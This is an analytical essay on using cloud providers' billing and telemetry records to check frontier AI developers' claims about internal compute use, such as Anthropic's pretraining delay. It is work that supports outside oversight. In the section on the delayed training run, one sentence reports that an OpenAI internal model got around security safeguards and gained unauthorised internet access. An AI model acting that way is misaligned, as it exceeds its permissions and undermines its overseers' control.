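# Cloud providers as independent record-keepers of AI developers' compute use

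## Why another company holds records of an AI developer's computing

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need huge numbers of specialised chips, and two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from compute providers, both hyperscalers (the largest are Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle) and newer specialist firms such as CoreWeave. To bill its customers, a provider has to know which machines it assigned to each of them and for how long. The developer and the provider therefore both hold records of most of the computing these developers do. Since 2023, researchers in AI governance have argued that the provider's records could help outsiders oversee what developers do.

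A check against the cloud provider's records would be most valuable for internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models within the company, for example to write code or do research. Outsiders have almost no other way to observe this use. But the provider's records are also weakest here, because a provider can measure how much computing a developer used, and to some extent what kind, far better than it can tell whether the computing served the developer itself or the developer's customers.

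### How a developer rents computing

The chips, called accelerators, specialise in AI calculations. Examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Several accelerators sit in one computer, called a node. Fast network links join nodes into a cluster that can work on a single job, and a data centre houses the clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic to more than a million. Their cloud partners owned virtually all of it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. The other big American developers, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, typically get their computing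 from a parent company, so their closest equivalent to a cloud provider is often their own corporate group.

The basic unit of rented computing is the accelerator-hour, one accelerator available to a customer for one hour. Customers pay for much of this capacity whether or not they use it. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its customers generally sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts for a fixed amount of capacity, and at the end of 2025 these contracts had an average length of about five years. The bill for reserved capacity therefore gives only an upper limit on how much computing a developer did with it, and the actual amount could be much lower.

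Google Cloud also offers shorter arrangements. Customers can start on-demand machines whenever capacity is available and keep them until they choose to stop them. "Spot" machines are heavily discounted, but Google can take them back at any time. For large jobs, Google offers reservations that give a customer exclusive access to a block of tightly networked accelerators. The type of purchase does not reliably indicate the type of job, because Google recommends the same reservations for training foundation models and for running them at scale. CoreWeave also advertises that its customers can move capacity between the two as their needs change.

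Once the machines are running, provider and tenant control different layers of them. For rented servers, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for the buildings, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that lets customers run separate virtual machines on shared hardware. The customer manages the operating system inside its own virtual machine, the software it installs there and its data. CoreWeave's managed clusters have no virtualisation layer, so the customer gets the bare machine, but CoreWeave still monitors the health of chips, nodes and racks so that it can replace failing parts before they stall a job. In both arrangements, the provider can observe the machine from outside, but the tenant controls what it runs.

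### Why internal use is hard to see

AI computing divides roughly into training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and inference, which runs the model to produce output. Companies use inference to develop models as well as to serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that before the final run that produces a named model, companies use computing for experiments at various scales, for training models that they never release, and for generating synthetic data. Generating synthetic data is inference, because it means running one model to write training material for another.

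Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately defines it by task instead. It includes any model that a developer uses for work such as AI research, training-data generation or the upkeep of its core infrastructure, even if the same model is sold to the public. This wider definition is more useful for counting accelerator-hours because an engineer at the developer and a paying customer may well be using the same model, but that overlap also makes internal use harder to measure.

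AI developers probably make considerable use of their own models internally. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders learn almost nothing about such use unless the company chooses to publish it. When a developer sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. But a model that only employees use has no customers and no release date, and the logs of its use belong to the company whose conduct is in question.

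California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to submit quarterly summaries about internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either law. They describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can only compel it through oversight. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose more, including the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month and measured in operations, GPU-hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). That would be a real improvement, but developers would still calculate the figure from their own logs.

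### What a second record adds

Cloud providers began keeping records for ordinary commercial reasons rather than for regulators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists these as billing customers accurately, selling them further services, maintaining and optimising the machines, catching fraud and abuse, and meeting legal duties such as financial record keeping. These motives make the records more trustworthy, because a provider loses revenue if it counts too few hours and can expect a customer whose bill runs to billions of dollars a year to dispute an overcount.

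A developer also cannot change its provider's invoices without the provider's help, whereas it can redefine a category in its own usage logs, or correct last quarter's figure, without any outsider knowing. Heim and colleagues compared how easily customers could falsify the different kinds of information that providers hold. Customers can fake many of the details they give about their identity. They can also disguise a job's power draw or network traffic by changing how the job runs, though probably with some loss of performance. But the technical facts used for billing, such as which hardware the customer requested and how many hours it used, are "highly difficult or impossible" for the customer to alter.

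Without such facts, outsiders have to guess even the size of a developer's fleet. For Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI relied chiefly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, had written for its own investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Press reports of cloud spending suggest a wider gap: $6.8 billion for Anthropic in 2025 against $16.3 billion for OpenAI, or about 42%. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic might have grown late in the year, or rented cheaper or less power-efficient chips, or that the two figures might rest on different accounting. An analyst with the providers' own lists of machines and dates could find out which explanation is right.

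A provider's figures occasionally become public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that SpaceX, in its May 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026. The passage of the filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced also names the facilities, Colossus and Colossus II, and includes a term that lets either side end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The public thus learned the price of one of Anthropic's largest inputs through its supplier's legal duty to disclose. But the passage doesn't show how much computing Anthropic would use, in accelerator-hours, or how it would divide the machines between research and customers.

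*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies incompleteness as the main limitation of cloud records, because one provider's data does not cover its competitors' machines or any that the customer runs on its own premises. This gap is serious for developers that rent from three or four firms at once.

### From know-your-customer rules to four roles

The idea of enlisting compute providers in oversight came from a concern about export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients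 and report suspicious ones. Microsoft's Brad Smith had already called for something similar in AI. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would identify any customer using more than a set amount of computing, along with its ultimate owners, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government.

They set the threshold in total computational operations, and their reason for thinking this practical is the seed of everything that followed. Providers bill for chips by the hour, and chip-hours convert into operations without anyone looking at the customer's code or data:

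maximum operations = number of accelerators × seconds available × peak operations per second

Suppose a customer has 1,000 H100s for one day, which is 24,000 accelerator-hours, or 86.4 million accelerator-seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision (8-bit) operations per second, so the customer could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10²³ of these operations. The real total will be lower because chips spend time idle or waiting for data.

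Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider can ask customers what they intend to do with the chips, but the answer "can be difficult to verify in practice", partly because training and inference both use a great deal of computing. They suggested starting from the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and the hours used, which tend to differ with the purpose. They also expected evasion. A developer could split a large project among several providers, much as some bank customers split their deposits to stay under the limit when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They left large-scale inference for later work. Their scheme was mainly meant to discover who was developing powerful models, but OpenAI and Anthropic are already known to be doing so. The part of the scheme that applies to internal use is the chip-hour calculation.

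In March 2024 Heim and Egan, now with six co-authors, widened the proposal. In *Governing Through the Cloud* they gave compute providers four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** it collects and retains high-level information about its customers and their use of its machines.
- **Verifier:** it checks customers' identities and what they report about their activities.
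- **Enforcer:** it limits or cuts off computing for customers who break the rules.

Record keeping is different from verification, which means testing a particular statement. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping "highly feasible", noting that it requires no active processing by the provider, which already gathers much of the information. In their example of verification, a developer reports that it used its chips to train several small models rather than one large model that would have fallen under stricter rules. The provider compares the report with the actual usage and flags any mismatch for investigation. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can estimate the quantity of computing and can probably recognise large-scale training and inference. Providers currently cannot check the code or data inside a job unless the customer opens it to inspection. For internal use, the distinction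 that matters is whether an hour of inference answered an employee or a paying customer, and that looks much more like a fact about the inside of the job than about its size.

A provider can keep records for years without verifying anything itself, and someone else, such as an auditor or a regulator, can use them for verification later. A provider can also keep records without reporting them. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases providers would hold the information privately and release it only when an existing legal power required them to.

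Later papers bring the proposal closer to covering a developer's internal use of computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that identification and record-keeping duties can in principle extend to inference, because the firms that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would add up the computing each customer received, using allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. Those audits are meant for customers under export restrictions, where the total is in dispute. With a frontier developer, the dispute is more likely to be over how the total is split between the developer's own work and its customers'. Could a provider's records confirm or contradict the developer's account of that split, and who may lawfully see those records?

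## Choosing a claim that the records could confirm or contradict

An auditor can't use a provider's records to test most of what a developer publishes about its internal use, so the first step is to choose a claim that the records could confirm or contradict. It also matters where the developer made the claim, because some documents carry penalties for false statements and others never become public.

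### Where developers make their claims

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the obvious place to look, since it makes developers report to a government about internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, and that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the Office in writing.

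The clause requires summaries about risk, but not accelerator-hours, numbers of staff or the names of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes companies as sending an assessment, but the statute requires only a summary of one. A company could comply without giving any figure that an invoice might contradict. Outsiders would not find out whether it had given one, because the law exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act and limits access within the Office to staff with a specific need to know.

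The safety framework that each large developer must publish is easier to obtain. It must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively". If a developer's framework defined it as a number of accelerator-hours, for example, an auditor could check the developer's usage against that number. The law also requires a transparency report for each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to third parties, so employees can use a model for months before a report is due.

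SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers also may not misstate how they follow their own frameworks. A false claim about computing would therefore break the law only if it bore on one of those subjects. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic would pay SpaceX for 35 minutes of computing at the agreed $1.25 billion a month. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

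Developers also publish risk reports and model cards, which at Anthropic run to hundreds of pages but may still omit information. Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Securities filings have fewer details about models, but errors in them have more serious consequences. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divided their computing between customers, research and other work. Developers would first put these figures in the SB 53 framework, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Until such reporting exists, the most specific claims are often in chief executives' public promises,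 which are the least formal source but sometimes include dates and durations.

### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Provider's record that bears on it | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total quantity | The developer rented no more than two billion accelerator-hours last quarter | Billing and provisioning records | Invoices that add up to more |
| Timing | The developer started no large training run before January | Provisioning records, plus telemetry on when the machines were busy | A large training job running in December |
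| Kind of work | A certain cluster ran inference only | Telemetry such as power draw and network traffic | A sustained pattern of training on that cluster |
| Purpose | Internal use took 10% of inference | None directly, though totals set outer limits | Claimed customer use that exceeds all the capacity the developer had |
| Conduct | Only the safety team used the new model, with monitoring switched on | Normally none | Almost nothing a provider holds; the developer's own access logs might |

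Claims further down the table are harder to test because more of the relevant facts are visible to the tenant and not to the provider. Dean and Larsen's proposal, for example, lists what a developer would have to log about each job before anyone could classify it. The log would contain the accelerator-hours, the chip type, the time window, the person or account responsible, the model, and the code, data or tokens involved. For inference, it would also record whether the output feeds into training and include a transcript where the developer is allowed to keep one. If an AI agent launched further jobs, the log would point to those too.

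A provider's billing records normally cover the first three items, which are enough to check claims about quantity and provide much of what is needed to check claims about timing. Invoices do not show the kind of work, but an analyst can infer it from physical measurements, with some error. The remaining items exist only in the developer's software.

Conduct ranks last because a developer can change it while the rented machines do almost exactly the same thing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, points out that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the public version. Staff may have privileged access to it, and the company may reserve it for valuable work such as automating AI research. The developer could give fifty more engineers access, or remove a restriction on what the model may do, without changing the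 cloud bill.

Similar claims can need very different amounts of evidence. One provider's invoices could refute a claim that a developer rented no more than a certain amount of compute, since other providers could only add to the total. To support that claim, an auditor would need invoices from every provider and a list of any machines the developer owns. If the claim is instead that the developer rented at least a certain amount, one provider's invoices could confirm it, but refuting it would require the full set of records. Claims about compute rented are also much easier to check against invoices than claims about compute used, because much of the reserved capacity may sit idle.

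### The delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Two of these steps are useful to compare because one is mostly about timing and the other about purpose and conduct.

The first claim concerns pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

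*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but Amodei announced a pause in general releases as a separate measure, to last until the company had improved its filters against misuse. Claims about releases and claims about training call for different evidence, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but only the developer and its providers can see whether a training run has begun.

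A provider's records could plausibly contradict the claim about pretraining. Provisioning records would show which large clusters Anthropic held in November and December, and telemetry would show whether tens of thousands of chips were working in sync for days. If they were, Anthropic would need to explain what the chips were doing.

Smaller-scale research makes the test harder. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that Anthropic has not paused this research and expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Telemetry would therefore show training throughout the delay even if Anthropic kept its word. The auditor needs a size above which a job counts as pretraining the next model, but Amodei gave neither a size nor a name for that model.

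A limit based on the developer's own history would probably work better than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At an H100's peak 8-bit rate, that many operations take about 14 million accelerator-hours. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, an assumption for illustration, a developer could reach the threshold in six weeks with about 35,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A training job that produces a "frontier model" under California law could therefore pass for smaller-scale research at Anthropic. The limit could instead be that no training job in the period may use more than half the computing of the company's last major pretraining run. The auditor would have to add up the parts of any job that stops and later resumes, since a developer can save a partly trained model and continue from there.

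Even with a well-chosen limit, the records can test only part of the claim. Amodei said that Anthropic *delayed* a run, which implies that it would otherwise have started one in November. Records can show that no run took place, but not what the company had planned. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised this problem, suggesting that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

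Older records would help a little in assessing that suspicion. If telemetry showed a huge run ending in October, the suspicion would look more plausible. A genuine delay would look more likely if a large new cluster had come online in early November and then run only small jobs, although faulty equipment could produce the same records.

As of early December, Anthropic's delay is still under way, so the records that would settle the claim do not exist yet. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, so only an early start would break the promise. A similar test would work for OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.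 Providers should already have the records for that month.

### The 14-day wait

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's second promise. He said that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier of capabilities forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model in "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and suggested that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

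A provider could help with the dates, but only partly. Training continues after pretraining, so Anthropic decides which day counts as the end of pretraining. It also decides which models advance the frontier.

During the 14 days, Anthropic's promise rules out only the use of the new model for capabilities research. Staff may still test the new model's safety and use older models for capabilities research, and customers will keep using the products they pay for. A provider would see all of these activities as inference.

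Inference is ambiguous because the computation is the same no matter who or what sends the prompt. Accelerators process the prompt and then generate the reply token by token, using the model's parameters at each step. They do this for a customer asking about a contract, an employee who wants help with code, and an automated research agent that may prompt a model thousands of times overnight.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, uses inference too. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only the last step is training in the narrow sense. Generating the attempts (called "rollouts") is inference, and Dean and Larsen count it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. So even an auditor who could separate training from inference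 perfectly would not know how much compute went to development and how much to serving customers.

Some accelerator-hours have two purposes. Dean and Larsen have a separate category for customer inference that the developer later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it. In their hypothetical disclosure, this category accounts for 2% of all computing, and the rest of the work of serving customers accounts for 19%. No measurement of the machine at the time could identify that 2%, because the second purpose arises only afterwards.

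The word "aimed" is also a problem. Suppose staff assess the new model's risks by testing how well it writes code, and their colleagues then use the results to plan the next model. Amodei's wording seems to permit this, since the aim was safety. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work, because they include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather count too much than too little. A rule based on effects is easier to audit than one based on aims, but the auditor would still need to know what the job was.

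*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes three things auditors would have to do to verify a wait of this type. First, they would have to confirm that no internal job ran the restricted model, which requires telling internal jobs from external ones. Second, they would have to rule out that the company was getting its research done through a publicly released model, either its own or a competitor's. Third, they would have to account for all the company's computing, which is the task cloud providers can contribute to most.

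Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, mentions two possible technical checks for identifying which model ran. One is to recompute a sample of the work and see whether the declared model gives the recorded output. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about a computation without revealing its data. Both go well beyond a provider's ordinary records. People inside the AI company may be a more practical source. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could at least ask who was using the new model and for what.

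The 14-day wait is harder to test than the pretraining delay but may matter more, so an auditor who picks claims only because they are easy to check may end up checking the less important ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for both promises from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians, and the model's uncertainty is wide.

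### "Consistent with" and "confirmed by"

A record is consistent with a claim if the claim could be true given that record. This is a low bar. The record confirms the claim only to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the claim were false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

strength of evidence = probability of the record if the claim is true ÷ probability of the record if the claim is false

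A ratio of 1 means that the record has no bearing on the question. The ratio for the 14-day wait is roughly 1, because Anthropic's providers would see heavy inference during those two weeks whether or not the company kept its promise. Their records would be consistent with the promise but would not confirm it.

The pretraining delay is a more promising claim to test. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an auditor with telemetry from every provider would detect a secret pretraining run 95% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. The auditor is then 20 times as likely to find nothing if Anthropic kept its word (a probability of 1) as if it didn't (0.05). Now suppose that the auditor can see only half of the machines, and that a secret run is equally likely to be in either half. The chance of missing the run rises to 0.525 and the ratio falls from 20 to about 1.9,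 so the audit would hardly be worth doing.

The ratio also depends on which alternative the auditor is considering. If Archimedes was right and Anthropic had no run due in November, the records would also contain no run. Complete telemetry could therefore be strong evidence against a secret run but almost no evidence that the company gave anything up.

Arithmetic can sometimes settle a claim about quantity. If a company's complete records for its whole history total fewer than 14 million H100-hours and include no other chips, it cannot have trained a model above California's threshold from scratch. The only remaining doubt is whether the records are complete.

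A developer could word its promises so that outsiders can check them against a provider's records. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic could promise to keep each new model on one named cluster of a few hundred chips, with no network connection to its research clusters. A provider could then check the cluster's size, the dates and the absence of traffic. It still wouldn't know what staff did with the model inside the cluster, but having so few chips would limit how much research they could do with it. The arrangement would also slow safety testing, which needs computing too. And the provider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had put a second copy of the model elsewhere.

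## Finding who holds the records and how independent they are

Each provider has records only for its own machines, so an auditor first needs a list of every company that supplies a developer with compute. That list became much easier to compile for Anthropic in late 2026, when it had to describe its main supply contracts as part of applying to sell shares to the public. The contracts also show that the companies holding Anthropic's records own shares in it, compete with it and buy its products.

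### Where OpenAI and Anthropic rent

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a public share offering, and it amended the filing in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about 31% of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure contracts it had signed. An auditor who asked only those three companies for records would miss most of Anthropic's contracted spending.

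Much of the rest is with SpaceX and the landlords of Anthropic's planned sites. Zinner (2026) describes the SpaceX agreements in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The agreements have grown since May, when SpaceX disclosed payments of $1.25 billion a month. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Forlini (2026) describes the planned sites in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

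OpenAI filed its own IPO paperwork confidentially in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). The figures for its contracts are rougher because they come from announcements and press reports (Built In, *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*; ITPro, *Oracle is reaping the rewards of OpenAI's compute power spending spree*; ABI Research, *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*; and the investor Tunguz).

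| Developer | Supplier | Size and period of the commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029; either side can cancel from early 2027 on 90 days' notice | Zinner |
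| Anthropic | Google and others | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs delivered from 2028 to 2031 | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Landlords of its own planned sites | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Forlini |
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027 | ITPro |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Built In |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | ABI Research |
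| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22 billion | Tunguz |

Google Cloud also supplies OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's $122B push for AI infrastructure*, a brief news item that gives no contract size. Oracle supplies much of the capacity for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, puts OpenAI's capital spending at $46 million a quarter, too little to buy many data centres. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, with partners financing much of the construction.

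These sums are a poor guide to where a developer's chips are today. Oracle accounts for about 42% of the $710 billion that the table lists for OpenAI, but its $300 billion contract has not begun. Anthropic's largest minimum commitment is to Google, but Epoch AI thinks that Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs and rents out, plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. About 700,000 of those chips were on one campus in Indiana. Amazon's records would probably matter most for a claim about Anthropic's conduct in 2025.

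Some machines that run a developer's models do not appear on the developer's bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud platforms, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay Microsoft for the equivalent computing, which may have been as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. An auditor who compared the two developers' invoices would count this work for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. This work is also the easiest inference to classify by purpose, because the prompts come from the cloud company's customers.

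Anthropic has also built software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its providers, as Forlini explains. If Anthropic moved a project from Amazon's machines to Google's, Amazon would see a job end and Google would see one begin, but only Anthropic's logs would show that both jobs belonged to the same project.

### Developers that supply themselves

Google DeepMind has no outside record-keeper when it trains models on its parent's TPUs, because the supplier and the user are the same company. Google Cloud keeps billing records for its outside customers. Google presumably also tracks how much computing each division uses, but without the commercial pressures that keep an outside customer's bill accurate. Epoch AI could not establish how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's older businesses rather than frontier AI.

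Meta also supplies most of its own computing capacity, but it rents some. NDTV reported a six-year cloud agreement with Google and talks with Oracle over a deal worth about $20 billion. Google's records could reveal a large job on the machines Meta rents from it, but they couldn't rule out one on Meta's own machines.

SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic and also has its own AI division, SpaceXAI. It told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its contracts with outside customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. SpaceX therefore holds an outside record of Anthropic's compute use, but no other company holds an equivalent record for SpaceXAI.

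When a company supplies its own computing, an auditor has to rely on the company's outside suppliers for records. Chip makers know how many accelerators they delivered, and electricity companies know how much power a site drew. An auditor can use those records to put an upper bound on how much computing the company did, but would learn very little from them about how it divided the work.

Anthropic is moving some way in the same direction. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners will find land and power and will build and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Forlini reports that one aim is to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors, and that Anthropic expects these sites to take a growing share of its investment in computing. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global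 Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Outside companies will still own these buildings and much of the equipment, but a landlord that collects a fixed rent has no commercial reason to count accelerator-hours. Unless the leases require metering, the landlord's records may show little more than which machines Anthropic had and from what date. Cloud records could then cover a smaller share of Anthropic's computing in 2029 than they do now.

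### When one provider rents from another

Cloud companies also rent from each other. Nebius, a specialist provider, agreed to supply Microsoft with GPU capacity worth $17.4 billion over five years, according to NDTV. In October 2026 Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other firms was arriving late, as Sean notes. When Microsoft rents these machines to its own customers, several companies hold records of the same chips, each under a different customer's name.

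Suppose that Microsoft assigned 10,000 of Nebius's chips to an AI developer for 30 days. The records would probably divide like this:

| Company | Customer on its invoice | What its records would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building, if separate | Nebius | The lease, the power supply and the cooling |
| Nebius | Microsoft | Which chips it installed, when it handed them over, faults and repairs |
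| Microsoft | The developer | The accelerator-hours it charged and the accounts to which it assigned the machines |
| The developer | None | Jobs, models, users and purposes |

Either Nebius or Microsoft could hold the telemetry, depending on which of them operates the machines, so the auditor would have to read the contract between them.

The 10,000 chips come to 7.2 million accelerator-hours, and both Microsoft and Nebius would have billed for them. An auditor who added the two sets of records would get 14.4 million, twice the real figure. An auditor who checked only Nebius's records would find no mention of the developer. It is safer to count hours on the contract that names the developer (or one of its subsidiaries) and use the records of suppliers further up the chain as a check.

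Subcontracted capacity provides a useful check because two companies with separate accounts have recorded the same chips. Using several providers does not do this. Amazon cannot corroborate what Google reports, so a developer with four providers does not have four independent records of the same compute. If Microsoft left a cluster it rented from Nebius out of its answer, Nebius's records could show that the cluster existed, though not who had used it.

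### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The most detailed public evidence on the ties between providers and developers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without investigating a particular offence. It requested contracts and documents written for senior managers, not records of computing use.

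The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on information the companies supplied up to September 2024. FTC staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they withheld many details as trade secrets, so their findings often concern "at least one" partnership without naming it.

According to the FTC's tally of public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, for a total of $24.3 billion. Press reports had described revenue sharing in each partnership, and the companies' internal documents confirmed it in more than one. The investors therefore stood to gain from the developers' sales as well as from any rise in the developers' value.

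Much of the invested money was to return to the providers as cloud spending, an arrangement the FTC calls "circular spending". Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. At least one provider said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the cloud contract. But the internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

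Some providers also had a say in the developers' affairs. At least one partnership gave the provider's executives a right to be consulted. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

The providers learned a great deal from these arrangements. At least one received its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Some partnerships gave the provider access to the developer's models and training methods, and at least one let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

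A provider's partnership with a developer could help an auditor. A partner that knows both how many accelerator-hours the developer bought and how much the developer's customers paid could roughly estimate how much computing went to those customers, whereas a provider without such a partnership would know only the hours. But the partner also has more to lose if the estimate embarrasses the developer.

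### The stakes in 2026

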